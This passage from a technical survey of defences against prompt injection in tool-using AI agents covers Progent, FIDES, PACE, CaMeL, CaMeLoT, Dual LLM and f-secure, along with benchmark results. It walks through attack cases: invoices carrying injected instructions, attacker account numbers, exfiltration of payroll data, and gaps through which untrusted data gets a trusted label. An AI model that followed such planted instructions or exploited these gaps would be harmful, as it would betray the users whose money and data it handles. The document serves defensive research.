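The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before it sees anything from outside. After each call, it decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker may have written that result, so a separate program checks the proposal. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

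A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks this for all possible arguments. Any other update needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "monotonic confinement": between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved utility. The software approved every policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote policies, not the confinement guarantee. With the first policy and no updates, the rate was 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

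Only 6% of updates were expansions, which means few interruptions in AgentDojo's short tasks. At the same rate, though, an agent that made 1,000 updates would ask for approval about 60 times.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that using a language model to update them adds a new weak point. It recommends evaluating the updates with a separate model, isolated from the agent. The solver partly addresses this objection, because a manipulated model can't add a permission unnoticed if somebody reviews expansions. But the solver only compares two policies, so if the first one was too permissive, every narrower version may be too permissive as well.

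### Testing Progent against an attacker who knows about it

Most of these results come from attacks that existed before the defence did, which makes for a weak test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on twelve defences that rely on filters or on the model's own training. Attackers who knew the defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success.

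Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of this type on Progent, using parts of three AgentDojo settings. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer, and repeated the whole experiment three times.

| Condition | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
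| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues say this may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tested one defence, one weak model and one handwritten attack template, on eight user tasks per setting. In the workspace setting, which makes up a third of the average, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so those results can't show whether the defence works. They didn't try automatically optimised attacks, or attacks that use only calls the policy already allows. They say the result is consistent with fixed checks outside the model being harder to defeat than filters, but doesn't establish it.

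With Progent, the agent failed about two-fifths of the tasks it completed undefended, and it made about 15 times as many model calls per task. Using a stronger model to write the policies might reduce the failures, since Shi and colleagues saw few additional failures with GPT-4o.

### The two label rules

Progent checks what a call would do, but it doesn't record where the call's arguments came from. Costa and colleagues' two basic policies use that information. Suppose the agent proposes a tool call with arguments a₁ to aₙ. Let ℓ be the label on the decision to make the call, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels on the arguments.

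**Consequential actions.** The software allows a consequential call only if

ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, any).

A single untrusted argument is therefore enough to block the call.

**Confidentiality.** Let R be the set of people who can read what the call sends, such as an email's recipients. The software allows the call only if every argument it sends has a label (any, S) with

S ⊑ R.

S is the set of people allowed to read the argument. For sets of readers, R ⊑ S means that everyone in R is also in S, so nobody receives data they aren't allowed to read.

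The following cases show how the rules differ. They assume that sending an email counts as a consequential action.

| Proposed call | Consequential-action rule | Confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction makes the agent email the payroll file to a stranger | Blocks | Blocks |
| An injected instruction makes the agent delete the user's calendar | Blocks | Allows, because the call sends nothing |
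| The user asks the agent to email the payroll file to an outside accountant who isn't on its list of readers | Allows | Blocks |
| The model, having read only trusted data, emails the budget to the wrong person by mistake | Allows | Blocks |
| The user asks the agent to email a colleague the text of a public web page | Blocks | Allows |

The consequential-action rule alone stops a stranger from steering the agent, but it allows any disclosure that comes from trusted data. Costa and colleagues relate this to "robust declassification", the older idea that secrets may leave only through a decision no attacker has influenced. They assume such a disclosure is intentional, which is reasonable in the accountant example but wrong in the misdirected budget example. The confidentiality rule alone lets a hijacked agent delete files or make payments.

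Enforcing both rules blocks the first four calls in the table, including the accountant's email, which the user wanted, as well as the harmless email about the web page. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues therefore used looser combinations. Emails and chat messages could go out if either the recipients were allowed to read the content or the decision to send was trusted. A message containing an untrusted link failed the confidentiality test, because opening a link can leak data. Only one tool, which adds people to a calendar event, had to pass both tests. For most of the others, including every payment tool, the software checked the label on the decision but not the labels on the arguments. No attack they judged genuine got past these policies.

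### The right tool with an attacker's account number

A check that ignores the arguments' labels misses the fraudulent invoice. The user asked for the payment, so the decision to call `send_money` can be trusted even though the account number came from an outsider. The policy that Costa and colleagues used for payments would let this call through. Their perfect score is consistent with this, because the attack they ran plants instructions for the agent to follow, and a false account number works without any.

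Restoring the arguments' labels blocks the fraudulent payment, but it also blocks many useful calls. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proves that this is unavoidable for any check that makes one decision about a whole call. The proof compares two calls to a tool that sends a message. In the harmless one, the user chose the recipient and the body comes from an outside source. In the attack, the outside source also determines the recipient. If the labels are listed in the order decision, recipient, body, their joins are

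- harmless call: T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U
- attack: T ⊔ U ⊔ U = U

Both calls have the same joined label, so a check on that label has to allow both or block both. Checking only the decision to make the call doesn't help either, because that decision is trusted in both cases. The software can distinguish the calls if it keeps a label for each argument and requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted body.

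Progent's argument patterns handle this case well if the user names the account, because the policy can then allow only that account. If the user just says "pay the invoice", the first policy may have to allow payments to any account. Once the agent has read the invoice, the policy writer may restrict payments to the account named there. The solver would classify this change as a narrowing and apply it without approval, and the policy would then allow only the fraudulent payment. Shi and colleagues state that Progent's scope excludes attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

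### PACE and the origin of each argument

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call just before the tool acts. It combines a check on the call's effects with a record of where each argument came from.

1. The software freezes the call, so that nothing can change the arguments after the check.
2. It compares each argument with a record of the values that have appeared so far. If it finds a match, it links the argument to that value and its origin.
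3. It uses a description of the tool to work out the call's concrete effects, including which resource the call changes and which arguments determine the change.
4. It checks whether untrusted or protected data has a recorded path to an unsafe effect. If so, it proposes a way to cut the path, usually by blocking the call.
5. It checks whether the user's request authorises the effects.
6. After the call, it records the outcome for use in later checks.

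For the authorisation check, the software turns the user's request into a permission with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and time. It bases the permission only on the user's message, so text from the model or a web page can't create or widen it.

In the invoice case, a permission that names Acme's real account would rule out any other account. If the request names no account, the record can show that the account number came from the supplier's document, but somebody still has to decide whether the supplier may choose where the money goes.

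Li and colleagues switched the checks on and off with Qwen-3.8-27B to measure how much each one contributes. These are the results for their AgentDojo sample.

| Checks in use | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Authorisation check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check alone is almost unusable because most useful calls depend somehow on outside data. A single label on the context has much the same problem. Checking what the user authorised stopped the same attacks and interfered much less with useful work. On the full benchmarks, the full system completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent. It did worse on a sample from AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, completing 33.3% compared with 66.7% for the undefended agent.

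Li and colleagues prove their formal guarantees for a strict version that keeps every cut and rechecks the final call, but they tested a looser one. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authorisation check approves it, and it can repair some calls without checking them again. That explains how it completes so many tasks, but it no longer guarantees that untrusted data can't reach a restored call.

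The record of origins can also fail to show where a value came from, because if the model paraphrases a passage, the new text may match nothing in the record. PACE detects protected values in several standard encodings, but not in a paraphrase or a translation.

### Harmless calls that are harmful together

*STAC* (2025) studies chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but cause harm in combination. For example, an agent reads the payroll file and then posts a message on a public page, both of which it is allowed to do. A check that keeps no record of earlier calls allows both. The confidentiality rule blocks the second call if the message draws on the file, because the message's label still lists who may read the payroll.

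A label is therefore a form of memory, but it doesn't count earlier actions. Suppose a policy limits each payment to $100 and the agent makes ten payments of $90. Every call is within the limit, and no label changes between the first payment and the last. To enforce a total limit of $100, the software has to add up the payments. PACE's permissions can include such a budget. Costa and colleagues note that their design could easily record the whole sequence of actions and check any condition on it.

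Sometimes another system keeps the history that a check needs. A bank's records show how much the user has paid today, so the software can look up the total before it allows another payment. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that serve a shop's customers, includes a defence of this type. The defence checks each proposed change using the tool call's arguments, the current database and earlier tool results, without calling a model. It can miss violations that are visible only in the conversation. If a shop requires the customer to confirm an exchange, the database may not show whether the customer did so.

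*TACT-Bench* also tests a checker that uses a language model to read the whole conversation. If the checker encounters an error, it lets the call through. *STAC* similarly proposes prompting the agent to judge each call against the full conversation. Both can consider more than a fixed rule can, but their decisions depend on a model's judgement.

| Case | What the software has to know |
|---|---|
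| A payment to an account outside a fixed list | Only the call and the list |
| A deletion that an email suggested | Whether untrusted data influenced the decision |
| A payment to an account number taken from an invoice | Where that argument came from |
| A public message based on the payroll file | Who may read the data in the message |
| Ten small payments that exceed a total limit | The sum of earlier payments |
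| An exchange that the customer never confirmed | What the customer said |

When an agent pauses between tasks, this information has to persist across context window resets. If the running total is lost at each reset, ten payments made on different days will all be approved, even though the second should have been blocked for exceeding the limit.

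## Labelling each value and keeping it out of the planner's view

To require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body, the software needs a separate label for each argument of a tool call. An email tool can supply separate labels, for instance by marking the sender's address as trusted and the body as untrusted. But once the model has read both, everything it writes is labelled untrusted, even a copy of the address, so the separate labels no longer help.

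Dropping the labels at that point would be worse. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence that labels every value, loses a value's label once the value enters the model's conversation, which can happen if the agent's program prints the value or asks for a summary of it. An attacker's account number that the model reads and types out again would then look trusted. Labelling each value is therefore useful only if the planner can work with untrusted values without reading them.

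### How FIDES hides a value

FIDES does this with variables. Its planner keeps the conversation history, one label for the whole history, and a memory that links variable names to labelled data. Costa and colleagues define the planner's behaviour in Algorithm 6, which works as follows.

1. When the user sends a message, the planner appends it to the history, joins its label to the history's label and calls the model.
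2. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares the result's label with the history's. If the result's label isn't at or below the history's, the planner stores the data under a new variable name, together with its label. Only the name goes into the history.
3. If the label is at or below the history's and the result has parts, such as the fields of an email, the planner repeats step 2 for each part. It leaves a simple value, such as a number, in plain view.
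4. The planner calls the model again. The history's label hasn't changed, because nothing more restrictive has entered the history.
5. When the model requests a tool call, the planner replaces every variable name in the arguments with the stored data and its label. The software then checks the policy and runs the call or refuses it.

The comparison in step 2 also hides data whose label is neither above nor below the history's. If the agent has read a payroll file, its history is labelled (T, H). A public web page is labelled (U, L), which is less secret but also less trusted, so the planner hides it.

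A simpler planner in the same paper hides every tool result. FIDES hides only results that would change the history's label, so the model can still read trusted dates and amounts and plan with them. The model can also ask to see a variable's contents, but the history then takes on that variable's label. Once the history is untrusted, hiding other untrusted values no longer protects integrity. For this reason, the FIDES-based agent in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reveals all its variables as soon as it opens one without the user's endorsement.

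### One email, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to message Ben on Slack with the text of the latest email. A stranger wrote the email's subject and body. The mail server has authenticated the sender's address and added the date, so the tool labels the address and date as trusted. The table shows only integrity labels. In their tests, Costa and colleagues also used only integrity to decide what to hide, and left confidentiality to the policies.

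| Event | Labels under FIDES | Context label, FIDES | Context label, basic planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Request T | T | T |
| The model requests `read_emails(number=1)` | Call T, argument T | T | T |
| The email arrives, and FIDES stores the subject and body as variables | Sender T, date T, subject U, body U | T | U |
| The model requests `send_message` to Ben, with `#read_emails_0.body` as the message, and FIDES substitutes the text | Call T, recipient T, message U | T | U |
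| The tool confirms that it sent the message | Confirmation U | T | (the policy has already blocked the call) |

In the fourth row, the model has written only the variable's name, which is trusted. The untrusted text is inserted after the model has written the call, so the text can't have influenced the choice of tool or recipient.

A tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments, so in the last row even the word "sent" becomes untrusted and FIDES hides it from the planner. To let the planner see whether the call worked, the tool's developer has to give the status its own label and justify that label.

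The method works here because the task is what Costa and colleagues call data independent, meaning that one sequence of tool calls and one final answer solve it whatever the mailbox contains. A planner that hides all results and can't look inside them can solve only such tasks. If the user asks for a summary, FIDES can pass the variable to a quarantined model and get the summary back as another variable. But to do whatever the email requests, the planner needs some information from the email first.

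A partly hidden result can also lead the model to guess. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a new password if any recent transaction looks suspicious. FIDES showed the model the amounts and dates but hid the subject lines. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening any subject lines. The label checks allowed this because the model had read only data labelled as trusted.

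### A limit for each argument

Kolluri and colleagues write a policy as a set of limits, one for the decision to call the tool and one for each argument. If the decision has the label ℓ and the arguments have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the software allows the call only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i,

where π is the limit on the decision and πᵢ is the limit on argument i. For the message to Ben, a designer could set these limits:

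| Part of the call | Least trusted label allowed | Label in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | T | T |
| Recipient | T | T |
| Message | U | U |

The call passes. If an attacker's text had supplied the recipient, the second row would fail and the software would block the call. A check on one joined label can't distinguish between these two calls.

Separate labels aren't enough if the tool has only one limit. The join of several labels is at or below a limit p exactly when each label is:

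ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊑ p if and only if ℓᵢ ⊑ p for every i.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, checks tool calls this way, so it has to hold the recipient and the body to the same standard. But it checks each item it displays to the user separately, and a forbidden item doesn't cause it to reject the whole plan.

Even with a limit for each argument, the stranger's words still reach Ben, who may believe them.

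### Paying the invoice

When the agent fetches the fraudulent Acme invoice on Monday, FIDES stores the contents in variables because an outsider wrote the invoice. The planner never reads the instruction hidden in the invoice, so the instruction can't make the planner forward the bank statements.

On Tuesday, if the software has kept the variables and their labels, the planner can request a payment and name the variable that holds the account number. Hiding the number doesn't prevent this fraud, because the planner would pass on the attacker's number without seeing it. But the number has the label U when the software substitutes it, so a limit of T on the payment tool's account argument blocks the call.

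To pay a genuine invoice under this limit, the planner has to look up Acme's account in the user's trusted list of payees. It can still take the amount from the invoice if the policy allows an untrusted one, preferably with a cap, since the attacker may have changed the amount too.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a less strict rule. The policy's author marks the user's instruction and selected fields in the company's own systems as trusted. The software accepts a value from a tool's output if the same value appears independently in that trusted context. If the payee list is one of the trusted fields, the software accepts Acme's real account number even when the agent copied it from the invoice, and rejects the attacker's number. This leaves a smaller gap, because an attacker who knows the account number of another payee, such as the user's landlord, could print it on the invoice and send Acme's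 money there.

### CaMeL's sources and readers

CaMeL takes the separation further by having the planner write the whole plan before any tool returns a result. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model turns the user's request into a plan in a restricted form of Python, an interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools, and a quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text. A FIDES planner instead chooses each call in turn and can open a variable, though its context then takes on that variable's label.

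The interpreter attaches two records, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to every value:

- its sources, meaning where it came from;
- its readers, meaning who may see it.

For example, a calendar event may be readable only by the user and the people invited. Its description is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted otherwise.

Each tool's policy is an ordinary Python function. Just before a call, the interpreter gives the function the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities. The function returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason. For example, the policy for changing a password checks that the new password came from a trusted source.

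CaMeL's records are no more expressive than labels in a lattice. When CaMeL combines two values, the result has the sources of both and only the readers they share. Sets that combine by union and intersection form a lattice, and FIDES's labels can be such sets too. CaMeL's policies, however, can express more than FIDES's. A FIDES limit can only require that a label be at or below a certain point in the lattice. A CaMeL policy is a Python function, so it can also look at the argument's content, treat one supplier differently from another, or apply one rule to small payments and another to large ones.

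This freedom can make overcautious labels unsafe. With a limit, adding a source to a value can block an allowed call but can never allow a blocked one, so listing too many sources is always safe. With a Python function, adding a source can also allow a blocked call. Suppose a company writes a policy that blocks payments based on a supplier's text unless a manager is also among the sources. If the plan mixes an unrelated sentence from the manager into the same value, the payment goes through. Overcautious tracking could also allow the payment by listing the manager as a source when the manager contributed nothing.

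Somebody also has to write and maintain all these functions. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) expect that in companies with hundreds of tools, separate functions would contain duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole. They recommend a declarative policy language such as Rego, with shared rules for common cases. FIDES needs policies too, but a few generic limits can cover many tools, and a reviewer can compare two limits more easily than two programs.

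Correct policies still depend on correct tracking. Tracking is harder in a programming language than in a simple loop because every language feature has to pass labels on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter marked untrusted values as trusted when a plan inserted them into fixed text. A plan that put the invoice's account number into a text template could therefore have removed the label meant to block the payment.

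### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL evaluates its policies when the plan reaches a tool call, so in a long task the agent may work for hours before a policy blocks the last step. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks the plan before any tool runs.

It translates the Python plan into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program, and records which tool the plan calls there and where the arguments came from. Because the software doesn't yet know what the tools will return, it assumes that the plan could take either branch of a condition and could leave a loop after any number of rounds. A model checker, which is a program that examines every possible path through such a machine, then tests the rules. One rule is

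AG(call_send_direct_msg ⇒ recipient_trusted).

AG means "at every point on every path". In words, the agent must never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient.

In one example, the plan reads a Slack channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends an email to that address. CaMeLoT marks the address as tainted and tracks it to the recipient argument, where it breaks the rule. The model checker returns the steps that led to the violation, and the software sends a description of them to the planner, which can repair the plan.

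CaMeLoT's rules can also cover the order of actions, which labels don't record. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on an agent that responds to security alerts, with rules such as "get approval before isolating a computer". They altered a safe plan in seven ways, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL that tracked only taint caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows the difference in scope, not how often such faults occur. One of the seven plans never isolated the infected computer. A rule about the whole plan can catch that omission, but a check on tool calls can't because there is no call to check.

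Some facts don't exist before the run, such as who will have access to a shared file when the agent sends it. If a value's trust depends on something unknown, CaMeLoT treats the value as tainted. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 integrity policies for AgentDojo tools with side effects. It leaves rules about private data largely to CaMeL's checks during the run.

On AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, 22 plans failed under both systems because they didn't do what the user wanted. Of the other 75, both systems allowed 42 and blocked 17. CaMeLoT alone allowed 9, most of which CaMeL blocked because of who could read something. CaMeL alone allowed 7, and 6 of those were in the workspace setting, where CaMeLoT could only partly reproduce the trust labels for 13 of the 14 functions that return data. CaMeLoT's caution probably accounts for most of these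 extra blocks. Each system misses some of what the other catches, so CaMeLoT runs in addition to CaMeL's checks.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. To define it, fix the sequence of steps that the agent takes, and let g be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. Take two versions of the data, d₁ and d₂, that agree on everything public but may contain different secrets, written d₁ =_L d₂. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every sequence of steps it can take,

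d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

In other words, if the secrets changed and the agent repeated the same steps, the public data would be the same. An agent that copies a payroll file to a private folder passes this test, but one that posts a salary on a public page fails because a different salary would change the page.

The definition holds the steps fixed, so it ignores what the choice of steps reveals. Suppose an agent publishes a prewritten notice only if the highest salary exceeds $100,000. Explicit secrecy allows this because the notice contains nothing from the payroll file, but anyone who sees the notice learns something about the file. Such a leak can be large. Tallam and Miller describe a loop that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number specifies, so the website's access log reveals the number. The definition also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

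Integrity gets stronger protection in practice, because a policy can require both the decision to call a tool and the call's arguments to be trusted. But the proof concerns secrecy and assumes the model is deterministic, whereas the output of deployed models is usually partly random. Garby and colleagues allow for this randomness. They designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof of a stronger property that also covers influence through decisions.

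Costa and colleagues' proof also relies on knowing which stored data each tool reads and writes. If a tool reads a confidential file that its description doesn't mention, the software may label the result as public.

### Who assigns the labels

In Costa and colleagues' tests, wrapper code around each tool labelled the data as it came in. The wrapper can often infer the labels. For example, an email's readers are its sender and recipients, although one of them may have forwarded it to others.

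Integrity labels are harder to infer because "trusted" can mean either that a value is accurate or that an attacker didn't choose it. A mail server can verify that a message came from a given address, but an attacker who registers an address chooses its wording, and the planner will read that wording. FIDES also showed the model payment amounts in the password task, and anybody who sends the user money chooses the amount. Labelling these short fields as trusted is defensible because they leave little room for an instruction, but it is looser than the definition of integrity suggests.

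Documents that the user uploads raise the same problem, because somebody else may have written them. Tallam and Miller propose a separate tag for anything extracted from an uploaded file, so that a policy can keep it out of irreversible actions.

Microsoft had to make such choices for real services when it built the prototypes described in *Information-flow control*, which connect agents to outside tools. In these prototypes, GitHub's server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This is simple and mostly sensible, but an employee may paste a customer's email containing an attacker's text into a private issue, and that text then gets a trusted label. Connecting a new server takes more work, because somebody has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels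 from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy.

Developers will leave some tools unlabelled. Kravchenko and colleagues mark the results of these tools "unknown" instead of guessing a label. Their software keeps the label established so far and a list of the sources it still has to resolve, rather than treating "unknown" as a level between trusted and untrusted.

### How deep the labels go

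Most tools return nested data, such as a list of emails that each have fields and attachments. In FIDES, a label on one node of this structure applies to everything below it, so a developer can label the whole result, each field, or anything in between. In their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled only one level deep, so a dictionary inside another dictionary got a single label. This was enough for AgentDojo.

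Labels that each cover too much data force a choice between hiding useful data and trusting hostile data. *Causality Laundering* (2026) gives the example of a contact record in which the name is trusted but an outsider supplied the email address. If the whole record has one label, the agent either can't see the name or can send email to the attacker. Labelling each field lets the agent read the name while the software blocks any email to that address.

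Microsoft's prototype lets a tool label any node by giving its path in the data. A node without a label inherits one from the node above it, and a container without a label takes one from its contents. When a nested value becomes text for a model, its labels have to be merged into one. Garby and colleagues' language gives the text the join of all the labels inside the value, at every level of nesting.

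Even when every value is labelled, the structure that holds the values can carry information. A planner that sees a list of emails with hidden bodies can still count them, and strangers can influence that number. Field names are riskier because they can contain arbitrary text. If a tool returns a dictionary with file names as keys, the planner will read text written by whoever named the files. Either the label has to cover the whole dictionary, or the tool has to return the names as ordinary values that the software can hide.

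### The release in Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released a version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. It comes with the Python core package from version 1.3.0 onward and is still experimental, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

It labels each content item, which is one piece of a tool's output. A tool can return several items with different labels, but in the main example in Microsoft's documentation, a tool that reads bug reports puts the title, body and author into one item with one label. Developers who want a label for each field have to split the result themselves.

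By default, the software stores untrusted items as variables and shows the main model only their names. The policy check is coarser because, according to the documentation, it compares the tool's requirements with one context label that combines everything the model has read during the run. A developer can declare that a tool doesn't accept untrusted context, or set the most confidential context it accepts. Both settings apply to the whole tool, so they can't require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

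The release post describes the check somewhat differently, saying that a file-writing tool won't run if the path or the text comes from an untrusted source. The difference matters when hiding is switched on, because a hidden value leaves the context label trusted. If the software checks only the context label, the attacker's account number could pass from a variable into a payment. Developers should test this case before they rely on the module.

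The two pages also give different defaults for tools that a developer forgot to label. The release post says that the software treats their output as trusted and public, and invites comments on a stricter default. The documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, which is safer for integrity but not for confidentiality, because the agent could still publish private files that an unlabelled tool had read.

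The experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, is coarser still. It keeps one label for the context and attaches it to each tool call as a whole. Microsoft's message format can already carry a label on every argument, and the company lists finer labels as future work.

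## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Hiding untrusted text from the planner protects it, but some model still has to read an email before the agent can summarise it. Many designs therefore give the reading to a second model that has no tools, so that even if an injected instruction takes over this reader, the reader can't send a message or move money. This works well when the planner can write its tool calls without seeing the reader's output, but it is much harder when the next step depends on that output, as it often does in long tasks.

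### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with three components:

- a privileged model, which takes the user's request and has the tools, and so acts as the planner;
- a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text, has no tools and may "go rogue at any moment";
- a controller, which is ordinary software that runs the tools, stores their results and passes data between the models.

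If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, they work together as follows.

1. The privileged model requests the email and names the result `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
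5. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model sees the names of the two variables but not the text in them. Willison allows one exception, which is that if the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the reply is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. Everything else stays in a variable, including text that the quarantined model has rewritten, because a summary can repeat an injected instruction.

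Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also still trick the user by hijacking a summary so that it contains the user's private data in encoded form, with a request to paste it into a website for a funny picture.

CaMeL's designers later pointed out another weakness in the pattern. In an example Willison uses to explain CaMeL, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The quarantined model reads the meeting notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address. An attacker who can edit the notes can change the address, and the planner will then send the document to the wrong person. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that isolation protects the choice of tools, and that CaMeL adds capabilities to protect the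 data passed to them.

### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues give a formal account of which tasks suit this separation. They define a task as a request, a list of tools and a set D of possible starting states, such as all the mailboxes the user might have. For a starting state d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task, leaving out calls to the planner's own model. The task is data independent if

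⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D.

If no single sequence of actions works for every starting state, the task is data dependent, and the agent has to find something out before it can choose what to do.

They compare planners on three tasks that involve the user's latest three emails. In this comparison, a tool call counts as safe if the model generated it only from trusted inputs.

| Task | Planner that reads everything | Planner with variables | Planner with variables and a quarantined model |
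|---|---|---|---|
| Send the emails to somebody on Slack | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Summarise the emails and send the summary | Unsafe | Unsafe, because it has to open the emails | Safe |
| Create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting | Unsafe | Unsafe, for the same reason | Not possible without telling the planner something about the emails |

The first task works like the message to Ben. The second needs an extra call to the quarantined model, but it makes the same three calls whatever the mailbox contains, so it still counts as data independent. A hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, but the calls would still be the ones the user asked for.

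The third task is hard because the right sequence of calls depends on what strangers wrote. The agent should create an event if somebody has asked for a meeting, and stop otherwise. A planner that sees only a variable name can't tell whether anybody has asked. FIDES lets the planner see a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, and a second query then extracts the date, time and participants into another variable. Showing the planner that answer breaks the strict safety rule, although one bit is too little to hold an instruction.

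Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand. Their percentages correspond to 26 tasks that need only variables, 51 that also need a quarantined model and 20 that are data dependent. Data-dependent tasks are rare in the workspace setting (2 of 40) and much more common in banking (7 of 16) and Slack (9 of 21), partly because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

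AgentDojo's tasks are short, and longer jobs have more places where the plan can depend on data. A job of ten tasks drawn at random from AgentDojo would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one data-dependent task (1 − 0.794¹⁰). Real jobs aren't random mixtures, but a method that handles four-fifths of short tasks may still fail on most long ones.

### Planning step by step from trusted results

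*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes f-secure, a system that lets the planner read some results without exposing it to untrusted text. F-secure divides the agent into a planner, an executor that follows fixed rules, and a security monitor. The planner writes one step at a time in a set format that names the tool or model to run, its inputs and the expected output. An input can be a reference to an earlier result, such as `{Data_output:1}`. Before the planner writes the next step, the monitor loads the trusted parts of earlier results into the planner's context and leaves the rest as references.

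In their main example, the user asks the agent to read emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns three emails. Two are from colleagues, whom the user has marked as trusted, and give budgets of $724 and $1,024. The third is from an attacker and contains an instruction to send all the budgets to an outside address. The monitor shows the planner only the colleagues' emails, and the planner correctly notifies the manager.

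This task is data dependent, but f-secure can do it safely because it bases the decision on trusted data. It couldn't decide to create a meeting based on a stranger's email. The example also requires the user to trust everything in colleagues' emails, including any attacker's text that a colleague forwards.

Wu and colleagues prove a property that they call execution trace non-compromise. Take two collections of data, Q₁ and Q₂, that agree on everything trusted but may differ in everything else. For every request q and every sequence of steps π,

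Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

A stranger who changes an email therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. Unlike explicit secrecy, this property covers the choice of steps. It also allows for models whose output is partly random.

The guarantee has two limits. First, when a step fails, f-secure has the planner generate a new one, so a stranger whose data makes a tool fail may still affect what happens next. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on availability from their threat model. Second, as Girrens and Wang point out, f-secure doesn't check the integrity of every tool argument. It would still pay the attacker's account even though the planner never read the fraudulent invoice.

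Wu and colleagues tested f-secure on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool returns an attacker's instruction. The attacks succeeded in 17.4% to 51.6% of cases against undefended agents using four models from 2024 or earlier. None succeeded against f-secure. This follows from the design, since the test marked every tool result as untrusted, so the planner saw none of them.

### Writing the whole plan first

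CaMeL's planner, which writes its whole program in advance, learns nothing from tool results, trusted or untrusted. But the program can contain conditions and loops, so it can respond to data that the planner never sees. For the meeting task, the planner could write:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
wanted = ask_reader("Does anyone ask for a meeting?", emails)
if wanted:
    details = ask_reader("Extract the meeting details", emails)
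    set_event(details)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. The interpreter checks whether somebody wants a meeting and runs the matching branch. A hostile email can determine which branch runs, but it can't add a step to the program.

The tool descriptions are the one kind of outside text still in the planner's context. Most of the designs so far treat them as trusted because the developer wrote them or chose the tools. That assumption fails if users install apps from strangers.

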